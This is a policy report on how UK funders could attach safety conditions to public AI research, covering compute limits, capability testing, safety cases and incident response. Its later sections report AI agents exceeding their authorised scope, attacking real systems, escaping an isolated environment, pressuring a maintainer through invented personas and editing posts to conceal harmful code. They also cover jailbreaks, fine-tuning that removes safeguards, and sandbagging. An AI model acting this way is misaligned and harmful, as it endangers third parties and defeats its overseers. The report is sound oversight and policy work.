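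The panel only delayed the experiment, and during the delay a conflict of interest involving a patent came to light that none of the five criteria had directly addressed. Supporters of geoengineering research could fairly complain that the country gave up a harmless engineering test. But an ordinary safety review would have approved the test in June 2011, and the councils would have learned about the patent after the balloon had flown, when the damage to public trust would have been much greater.

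EPSRC adopted a framework for responsible innovation in 2013, drawing on the same researchers' work. It has four parts: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Oxford's lab, for example, hopes to train AI without vast data centres. Its researchers would anticipate by describing who could build a powerful model if they succeeded, which might include people who can't today. They would reflect by examining their own motives and assumptions, such as the belief that cheaper AI is always a benefit. They would engage by putting these questions to people outside the lab, and act by changing the research in response to what they learned.

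The framework is a good guide for a conscientious researcher, but it does not set a standard that applicants must meet. SPICE's team had to satisfy a panel before it could take the risky step, whereas an applicant to the lab competition could write 500 thoughtful words and win on the strength of the science, without anyone following up on what they wrote.

### What the stage gate panel could ask

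The panel that reviews the two labs could ask the framework's questions and require satisfactory answers. Each lab should describe the most capable system it expects to build or adapt in the next five years, and agree on when it will test that system for dangerous capabilities. The panel should check how each lab protects its model weights, who can halt an experiment, and whether anyone has decided in advance what the lab won't release. Because of what happened with SPICE, the panel should also ask who holds relevant patents and shares.

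The panel should also ask for a list of everything that went wrong in the first six months. A lab with an empty list has either run very unambitious experiments or overlooked problems. The panel must not punish a lab for a long and honest list, or labs will leave problems off future lists.

EPSRC hadn't settled the assessment process when it published the call, so it could add such criteria later. Even if the labs have submitted their proposals, the panel can raise these points at interview and EPSRC can write the answers into the terms of the second grant. If a lab answers poorly, EPSRC could keep it open by releasing the money for theory and withholding the money for autonomous agents, much as the councils let SPICE's modelling continue without the balloon.

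### How far 2 million GPU-hours goes

A funder could also attach a condition to the amount of computation, for example by requiring a review before any training run above a certain size. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each processor, a lab's yearly allocation yields

2 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk, would therefore take about three and a half years' allocation, all used on one model. No sensible lab would do this, so a limit at that level would barely constrain the labs.

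A lower limit, such as 10^24 FLOP, would be more useful. A lab would then need a review after using about 700,000 GPU-hours on one model, which is roughly four months of its allocation. Such a rule is easy to enforce because the supercomputer records how many processors each job uses and for how long.

But it misses projects that start with someone else's model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose a team downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters and trains it further on 100 million tokens of virology papers. That takes

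6 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP,

or about 29 GPU-hours. The original developer may have spent more than 10^24 FLOP giving the model its general abilities, and the team gets all of that for nothing.

| Use of computer time | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model, as above | 29 | 4.2 × 10^19 |
| Smallest AIRR access route, maximum award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
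| Largest award in the 2026 open access call | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Lab's allocation for one year | 2 million | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Lab's allocation for three and a half years | 7 million | 1.0 × 10^25 |

The smallest route, Gateway, is for newcomers who want to try out their code, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Gateway provides enough computer time to adapt a large open model more than 300 times. Removing a model's safeguards can take even less. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples undid much of its safety training.

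The amount of computation should therefore be only one of several triggers for a review, alongside the model that a project starts from, the data it adds and the tools it connects. Also, if the Oxford lab succeeds in making training much more efficient, a given number of FLOP will produce a more capable model, and any limit that EPSRC sets today will gradually become too high.

### Getting on to Isambard-AI

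UKRI manages access to Isambard-AI, deciding who is eligible and how much time they get. Either the University of Bristol, which runs the machine, or a public funder can approve a user, according to *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a presentation from STFC, the research council for large scientific facilities.

When a researcher clicks to accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, their institution enters into a contract. The institution promises to use the machine only for the project it described, and vouches for the answers it gave in any background checks. Users must not run malicious software, try to break the system's security or let other people use their accounts. The terms also ban illegal or immoral uses, with examples ranging from terrorism to insulting behaviour.

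The part of the terms titled "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" is mostly about national security. The only item specifically about AI requires users to follow government guidance and the law, and refers them to the Office for AI for details. The government has since absorbed that office into DSIT and then broken up DSIT. Hardly any British law applies to training a model, so a user could comply with this item without doing anything.

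The university's powers are better than its rules. It can suspend a user who seems to be breaking the terms, and halt any program if necessary to protect the system or other users' work. It can also close an account whose use poses a security risk to "the System or any third party". The reference to third parties is valuable because it would cover an agent that used Isambard-AI to attack someone else's computers.

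Responsibility for the ethics of each research project is less clear. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* contains extracts from the terms on which it received public money for its AI supercomputer. The terms acknowledge that such machines raise ethical and legal challenges, and make the university and its funder jointly responsible for ensuring that ethical issues in the funded project are considered. That project covers installing and running the computer. The terms expressly exclude users' research, so its ethics are left to each user's own institution and to whoever awarded the computer time.

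The largest recent competition, the *AI open access call*, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in 2026 for AI in science, including engineering biology and medical research. Applicants did most of the judging, and ethics was one of four criteria. Each applicant reviewed up to five rival proposals, assigned so that nobody could improve their own chances by marking others down. UKRI and the new science department made the final decision, partly by lottery among the good proposals.

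Distributed peer review is quick and avoids the need to recruit reviewers, but it is badly suited to finding dangerous projects. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, a reviewer gives a single rating of one to five stars for all the criteria. A brilliant proposal with a serious gap in its safety plans might get three stars, the same as a safe but mediocre one. Reviewers must not ask questions and should treat anything unclear as a weakness.

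The form also gives reviewers no confidential way to report a concern. Their comments go to the applicant unedited. There is a box for private notes, but UKRI tells reviewers not to use it because nobody will act on what they write there. A biologist who suspects that an applicant wants to design a more harmful toxin can therefore either say so in comments the applicant will read or find an email address for UKRI. Adding a private question, "Could this project seriously harm people outside the laboratory?", would take almost no effort. UKRI could then send the few proposals that receive a yes to someone qualified to judge them.

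### Two American conditions

The United States is building a much larger public platform for AI research. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to connect the Department of Energy's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, including agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The order requires the energy secretary to vet and authorise outside users, and to set strict rules for them on cybersecurity and data access. These users must also comply with classification, privacy and export-control rules.

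As with UKRI's trusted research rules, the priority is to keep valuable things away from the wrong people. This is reasonable for a department that also looks after nuclear weapons, but vetting gives little protection against badly designed experiments by trustworthy scientists. Any limits on what authorised users may have the agents do will depend on the department's detailed rules.

The American condition on synthetic DNA is narrower and in some ways better designed. Under a 2024 Biden administration framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Researchers don't need to be experts in biosecurity to choose the right supplier, and the funder can check their choice by looking at an invoice. Suppliers that want federally funded customers have to set up screening, and they will probably use it for all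 their other orders too.

The condition was due to take effect in late April 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan endorsed the basic requirement and called for proper enforcement instead of relying on suppliers' voluntary statements that they comply. As of early October 2026, suppliers were still waiting for guidance on the stricter screening due that month. A British university with American funding should therefore check the terms of its award rather than assume that the 2024 rule applies as written.

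Britain has had voluntary screening guidance for suppliers since October 2024. UKRI could require all its grantees to buy only from suppliers that follow it. The same approach might work for some AI projects. A funder could require grantees who rent commercial computers to choose a provider that verifies its customers and can shut down a runaway program.

### Rules without consequences

A condition does little good if nobody checks that it is met. In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what monitoring or audit would stop people from using the AI Research Resource to infringe copyright. In her answer, on Parallel Parliament, the minister described access agreements and said that "evidence or reasonable suspicion" of a breach may lead to penalties from suspension to legal remedies. She didn't mention any routine checks that might produce the evidence. Companies undergo checks before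 they get support from Sovereign AI, but another answer on Parallel Parliament mentions none afterwards.

Bristol can already ask users for information to check that they are following the terms. It could pick a few projects at random each month, compare what they are running with what they described, and ask which model they started from. A person has to do this because the machine's records don't show whether a job is training a model on chemistry or poetry.

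Penalties can also be too severe to use. UKRI could in theory reclaim everything it has paid to a laboratory that skipped a safety test, but this would probably destroy the lab, harm its doctoral students and embarrass the officials who chose it. Everyone involved knows this. Suppose there's a 10% chance that UKRI discovers the missed test and a 2% chance that it then reclaims the full £8 million. The expected penalty is

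0.10 × 0.02 × £8,000,000 = £16,000.

If UKRI instead checked half of all tests and withheld £200,000 whenever it found one had been missed, the expected penalty for missing a test would be £100,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a modest penalty can deter more than a severe one if people think it is more likely to be enforced.

UKRI's penalties for late paperwork increase with the delay. If a university sends its final expenditure statement more than three months after a grant ends, UKRI recovers 20% of the spending, and after six months it recovers everything. There is no comparable scale for safety breaches. One could start with a pause in computer time for the risky part of the project, followed by a delayed instalment and then a ban on new applications from the lab, with full recovery kept for deliberate concealment.

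Conditions also cost money, and universities often have to pay. EPSRC covers 80% of full costs, so if a safety lead costs £100,000 a year, the university pays £20,000 of that. If UKRI adds a duty partway through a grant, the university has to cover the cost from the existing budget and can ask for more only in exceptional cases. The first grants to the two labs can't be used for any item of equipment worth more than £25,000, which might rule out a separate, secure server for model weights. A university in financial difficulty will be tempted to meet such duties in name only, by giving the title of safety lead to someone who already has a full-time job.

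UKRI already pays some costs in full under a category it calls "exceptions". It could add required safety work to this category and let applicants budget for it separately. Reviewers could then see whether a team had asked for enough money, and applicants who budgeted properly for safety wouldn't look more expensive than those who didn't.

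## Testing systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour

A funder that makes testing a condition of a grant also has to say what the team should test and when. Otherwise the team can comply by running a test that almost any model would pass.

### What to test for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as carry out a cyber attack or help make a weapon. The evaluators want to know the most the model can do, so they ask it outright to do the harmful thing, switch off any protections that would make it refuse, and give it good tools and plenty of time. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical exercise, the model has to find a weakness in a practice system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

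Evaluators can also test what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four advanced models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed none, though two of the models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, often refused to help.

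Tests of a model's protections measure how hard it is to get round its refusals and filters. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting past a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the protections of every system they tested.

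A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so the funder should choose tests based on how the project could hurt someone. If a university plans to post a model's weights online, testing its refusals is almost pointless, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. The university needs to test what the model can do without them. If a team plans to let an agent work overnight on a private network, how the agent normally behaves matters more than how well it resists misuse by outsiders, because outsiders won't have access to it.

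### When to test

Testing can start before the main training run. Researchers train several small versions of the model, score each one, and see how the score rises with computation. A team planning a run of 10^24 FLOP could train versions with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, which together would use about 11% as much computation as the main run. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and studied how the resulting models behaved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

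Forecasts like this are rough, partly because small improvements in each step of a task can produce a sudden jump in success at the whole task. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the model must get every one right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in only 3% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it in 38%. A forecaster who looked only at completed attacks would see almost no successes from small models and then be badly surprised by a big one, so it's better to forecast success at each step. Even experts get such forecasts wrong. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two had done so by 1 December.

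Once training starts, the team can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Cheap automatic tests are enough for most checkpoints, and the team can reserve expensive tests for any that score much higher than forecast. The team can then stop training before the model develops the dangerous capabilities.

For most publicly funded projects, the most important test is the one done before the system gets tools or internet access. A team that downloads a finished model skips training and could connect it to the internet on the first day. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). Tests at this stage can still miss problems. When OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built for long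 tasks, it saw failures that its earlier tests had not captured and paused access (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)). Funders should therefore prefer projects that widen access in small steps and run a new test at each step.

The final test comes before release, though company safety policies typically call for testing afterwards as well, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Later testing is useful to a company that runs the model on its own computers, because it can withdraw the model. A university that has published the weights can test them again later but can do little about what it finds.

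### An attack in 32 steps

AISI's best-known test shows how much work a good test takes and how quickly it can go out of date. Narrow tasks measure single skills, but a real attacker has to combine dozens of them over hours or days. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, or cyber range, that a model has to take over in 32 steps, starting by surveying it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish the test, but human attackers vary a great deal, so this is only a rough guide to its difficulty.

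In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it 100 million tokens for each attempt. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Counting steps was sensible because if AISI had recorded only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that couldn't get started.

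In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts (ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The April version had not solved that range.

These results could make the model look more dangerous than it is. The network had no defenders and no defensive software, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network.

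The results could also understate what the model can do. Its score was still rising when it reached the token limit, so someone with a larger budget might have got further. This is a common and valid objection to capability tests. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the evaluators may only have run out of time or ideas.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range again had no human defenders, and the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that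 AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

Even so, the result was surprising, because Irregular, a private evaluator, had found in September that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The two findings may be compatible, since "hardened" can mean many things and AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. But a funder who had read only the September report would have been much less concerned about the model.

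### Attacks that nobody asked for

The Last Ones measures what a model can do when told to attack. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within limits it is given. The evaluators gave the model a security task in a simulation, with its cyber filters off. In 29.2% of runs, it completed an attack on software outside the task's scope. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the still older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, GPT-6 Astra occasionally ignored them.

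GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A university team that leaves an agent running overnight could easily set up a similar reply just to keep the agent from getting stuck. A team that switches to the newest model mid-project shouldn't assume it is also the best behaved.

AISI said the main limitation of this test is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could have led it to attack more freely because it thought nothing was real, or to behave better because it suspected someone was watching. More generally, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

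As a partial remedy, OpenAI suggests that developers track how often a model recognises a test, and block the model from proceeding if the rate is too high (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Another is to base tests on real incidents, as AISI did here. Agents in AISI's earlier tests had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, so this behaviour is not confined to simulations.

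A model may recognise that it is being tested, but this distorts capability tests less than behaviour tests, because a model can't fake an ability it doesn't have. It could still hide one it does have, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists deliberate underperformance among the risks the company is researching. A reassuring result therefore deserves more suspicion than a worrying one in both kinds of test.

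### How much ten attempts can prove

Mythos Preview succeeded 3 times out of 10, but a model with a true success rate of 15% or 50% could easily get the same score by luck. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%. A model at the bottom of that range would score 3 or more only about one time in forty, and a model at the top would score 3 or fewer just as rarely.

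The interval for the newer version's 6 in 10 is about 26% to 88%, so the two ranges overlap heavily. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would finish at least this far ahead by chance about 18% of the time. The newer version probably was better, because it also solved Cooling Tower, but the jump from 3 to 6 does not establish that by itself. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 attempts out of 10, which is even weaker evidence that it was worse than the April version of Mythos Preview.

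A safety test often ends with no failures at all, which is easy to over-interpret. If a model has a probability p of doing something dangerous in each run, the chance that it never does so in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten clean runs, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 26%, and after 100 clean runs, about 3%. The next table adds the cost of the runs at $168 each, which is the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

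| Runs without a failure | True rate could still be as high as | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 |
| 30 | 10% | $5,040 |
| 100 | 3% | $16,800 |
| 300 | 1% | $50,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $504,000 |

Suppose UKRI let a laboratory connect its agent to the internet if the agent made no unauthorised attack in ten simulated runs. An agent that attacks in one run in ten would pass about 35% of the time. The laboratory could also improve its chances without meaning to cheat. An agent that attacks in 20% of runs has an 11% chance of passing, but if the team makes a trivial change after each failure and retests it, the chance of passing at least once in five tries is 43%. UKRI should set the number of runs in advance and require the team to report every run, including those from before any changes.

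The acceptable rate also depends on how often the agent will run. At a rate of 3%, a laboratory that runs its agent 5,000 times a year could expect 150 unauthorised attacks.

In tests of what a model can do, one success should normally be enough to treat the model as dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. Someone with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. To allow for the evaluators' own limitations, the funder could also act when a model completes only part of a task, such as half of the steps.

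These calculations all assume that the test is well chosen. A thousand runs on one simulated network provide very little evidence about a different network, so a team that can afford 100 runs should probably spread them over ten scenarios. AISI has also released a free tool, optstop, that continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is good enough. This saves money, provided the team sets the stopping rule before it sees the results.

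### Deciding in advance what is too dangerous

A test result is useful only if someone has decided how to act on it. In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate protection, test their models against them, and publish how they would do this. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

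The companies choose their own thresholds. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For cyber attacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

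Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold takes judgement, since nobody can test it on real power stations. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra was Critical, and it tightened its controls before it was sure. This is the right way to use a threshold, because a laboratory that has to prove a model is dangerous before acting can use repeated inconclusive tests as an excuse to carry on.

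*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want the industry to agree on common thresholds. The first would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, as well as what the model can do. A small laboratory could apply a version of this threshold today by hiding fifty fake violations in an agent's records and counting how many its monitoring catches.

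### Making the case for safety

A threshold marks when a model needs more protection, but it doesn't establish whether the protection is good enough. A safety case is meant to do that, through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The idea comes from industries where accidents kill people, such as nuclear power, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use it to explain why their systems are safe enough to build or release. UKRI already funds expertise in the method at a centre in York, where Feakins, Habli and Morgan work. Their paper *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reconsiders how the method should apply to advanced AI.

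Suppose a university team claims that it can safely leave a flaw-finding agent running overnight on an isolated network. It might offer two pieces of evidence. The agent made no attempt to leave in 100 runs, so the rate of attempts is probably below 3%. Outside testers found that no more than 1% of attempts to get out succeed. Multiplying the two gives

0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003,

or 3 escapes in every 10,000 runs. This sounds safe, but over 5,000 runs a year it still allows for one or two escapes. The multiplication also assumes that the agent is no better at escaping than the testers were, and the agent's whole job is to find flaws that people have missed.

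Writing down a safety case lets readers see exactly where the argument is weak. Anthropic thinks a full safety case for advanced AI could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. The team described above needs perhaps five pages and an honest estimate. It would have to revise its case if it gave the agent a new tool, because the case covers only the setting it describes.

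Safety cases can also go badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote it had largely assumed the aircraft was already safe and treated the exercise as paperwork. A university team that wants to get on with its experiment will be tempted to do the same.

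In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. Its best idea, a remedy for the Nimrod problem, is to have someone other than the authors write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, which the training team has to answer. Senior managers then review the case, and each can veto the run, according to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

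The guidelines cover training only, and everyone with a veto works for the company. But by November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and there is some evidence that it acts on bad test results. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its authority.

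### Could a university make the same promises?

A public laboratory could adopt the Seoul commitments, since nothing in them depends on being a company. The hardest commitment is not to build a model it can't make safe. A public laboratory should find this easier to keep than OpenAI does, because it has no shareholders and its funder can keep paying the researchers while they work on something else. But it also has less legal reason to adopt the commitments. OpenAI (2026) now has a framework explaining how its safety practices fit the requirements of California's law and the EU's code of practice, neither of which is likely to require a British university to test the models it trains.

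METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers a draft policy for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. Under it, developers begin with cheap, preliminary tests and take on the more demanding measures only if the model passes a threshold of general ability. Most university models would never pass that threshold, which helps answer the obvious objection that testing costs too much.

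A laboratory that did would spend much less on computer time than on people. A hundred runs on a range like Zero Energy would cost about £13,000 at the prices above. Two evaluators, at a full cost of £100,000 a year each, would cost £300,000 over the 18 months of the first grants to the new laboratories in London and Oxford. That is a reasonable amount to spend on understanding the systems they build, at just under 4% of the roughly £8 million that each laboratory receives.

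Employing the same two people would take up 30% of the budget of a nine-month, £500,000 project like those in ARIA's call for AI scientists, which is too much. Small projects usually start from a model that someone else has already tested, so they can focus their testing on what they have changed. For example, a team that trains an open model on virology papers could run the same biology tests before and after training, and ask for help if the score jumps. The team doesn't need its own evaluators for this as long as it has someone to ask.

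### Who does the testing

The team that built a model can test it most cheaply and knows the most about it. But the team also wants a good result, and its members are probably not experts in bioweapons or burglary. Private firms can fill the gap. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made attack scenarios, and AISI credits the company with helping to design and build AISI's own ranges. Stormbreaker, a US Department of Energy tool for national laboratories and other users, lets them change one component at a time, such as the tools an agent has, and measure the difference. It can also make a task steadily harder until the model fails.

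Britain's nearest equivalent is Inspect, which AISI released as free, open-source software in 2024. A researcher supplies a set of problems, chooses how the model will tackle them and what tools it gets, and sets a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the test and keeps a full record, so an outsider can check the result or repeat the test on another model. With its public library of ready-made tests, a doctoral student could evaluate a model in an afternoon. But a model may have seen the published questions during training, and no ready-made test will suit a very unusual system. Using Inspect also does not make the tester any more independent.

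AISI has the expertise and no stake in the project, but it can test companies' models only with their consent. In September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. AISI had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

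A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The Americans said they wanted to secure their own systems before sharing the models with partners (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). This reason is understandable, so it could easily come up again.

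On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Bloomberg described this as a reversal of the American policy. When its reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the arrangement has lasted so far.

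The dispute matters to British research because many projects use American models. If AISI loses access, a funder whose grantee wants to connect the newest model to a laboratory robot will have to rely on the developer's own account of what the model might do.

It is unclear whether AISI tests any publicly funded British models. Its published results mostly concern models from large companies, and UKRI's standard terms don't require grantees to submit models for testing. This gap is odd, because the government could most easily insist on testing these models. No foreign government can object, and the developer has already agreed to conditions in exchange for the money.

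UKRI could close the gap by adding a condition that gives AISI the right to test any model above an agreed threshold that a grantee trains or adapts. AISI's small staff could test only a few models each year. For the rest, grantees could run a standard set of tests in Inspect and send AISI the full records, and AISI could repeat a few at random to check the results.

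## Containing experiments and responding to incidents

Testing whether a system is dangerous requires running it, often with its protections switched off. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September about agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI that had gone beyond what their operators intended over the summer. Every case arose in testing or development, which shows that research can do harm long before anyone decides whether to release a model. A funder therefore has to ask how a team will contain its experiments and respond if containment fails.

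### AISI's runs in July 2026

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range it had built with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. Both choices were common practice among evaluators.

AISI ran each agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. The security team watched the network for unusual traffic, but AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the runs as they happened.

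The 19 unauthorised actions mentioned earlier took place between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the runs, or 8%. Most came from the attempt to plant harmful code in a public software project, in which a Mythos 5 agent used invented people to pressure the maintainer, who decides which code is accepted. When someone challenged the agent in public, it altered its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on human vigilance.

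The 8% is an average over models with very different rates. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. By the formula used earlier for clean test results, a true rate of about 7% is still reasonably possible for those five. All these rates are rough because the runs influenced one another. One agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

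On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the source of traffic. Within minutes the evaluation team was reading the agent's records, and soon found the harmful code. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

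The response was quick, but detection was slow. The activity had begun on Saturday 25 July, and the worst sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). An alarm in the first hour would have prevented nearly all of it.

AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before it told the public. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

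AISI explained that in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going outside its limits. But some agents went outside the limits even though they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, which hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk when models were weaker, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Any laboratory could make the same mistake by upgrading its model without reassessing its containment.

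AISI staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of assuming it. The institute is adding live monitoring that can block an action, checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way, and auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

AISI acknowledges that it created much of the danger itself by removing protections that the public versions of these models have. This is a good reason not to infer that ordinary chatbots are deceiving software developers. It is much less reassuring about research, because a university team that studies misuse will want the same open access and absence of filters, and it probably won't have a security team watching its network.

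### How two companies lost track of their agents

The agents that breached Hugging Face in July started in an environment that OpenAI had isolated. They used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet, and combined weaknesses in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test they were taking, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

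According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. A public laboratory should be able to tell an outsider who asks, within hours, whether an attack is coming from one of its experiments. To do that, it needs a record of which agents were running, on which machines, and what they connected to.

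Anthropic's case involved a simpler fault, an error in setting up the test environment. The company searched the records of 141,006 cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems (Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026)). Irregular, the private evaluator, had provided the environment. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the error had given it access.

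All three models involved saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that they were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped of its own accord, and Anthropic thought even that model had gone too far. This seems like progress, but a laboratory can't rely on a model to notice its operators' mistakes.

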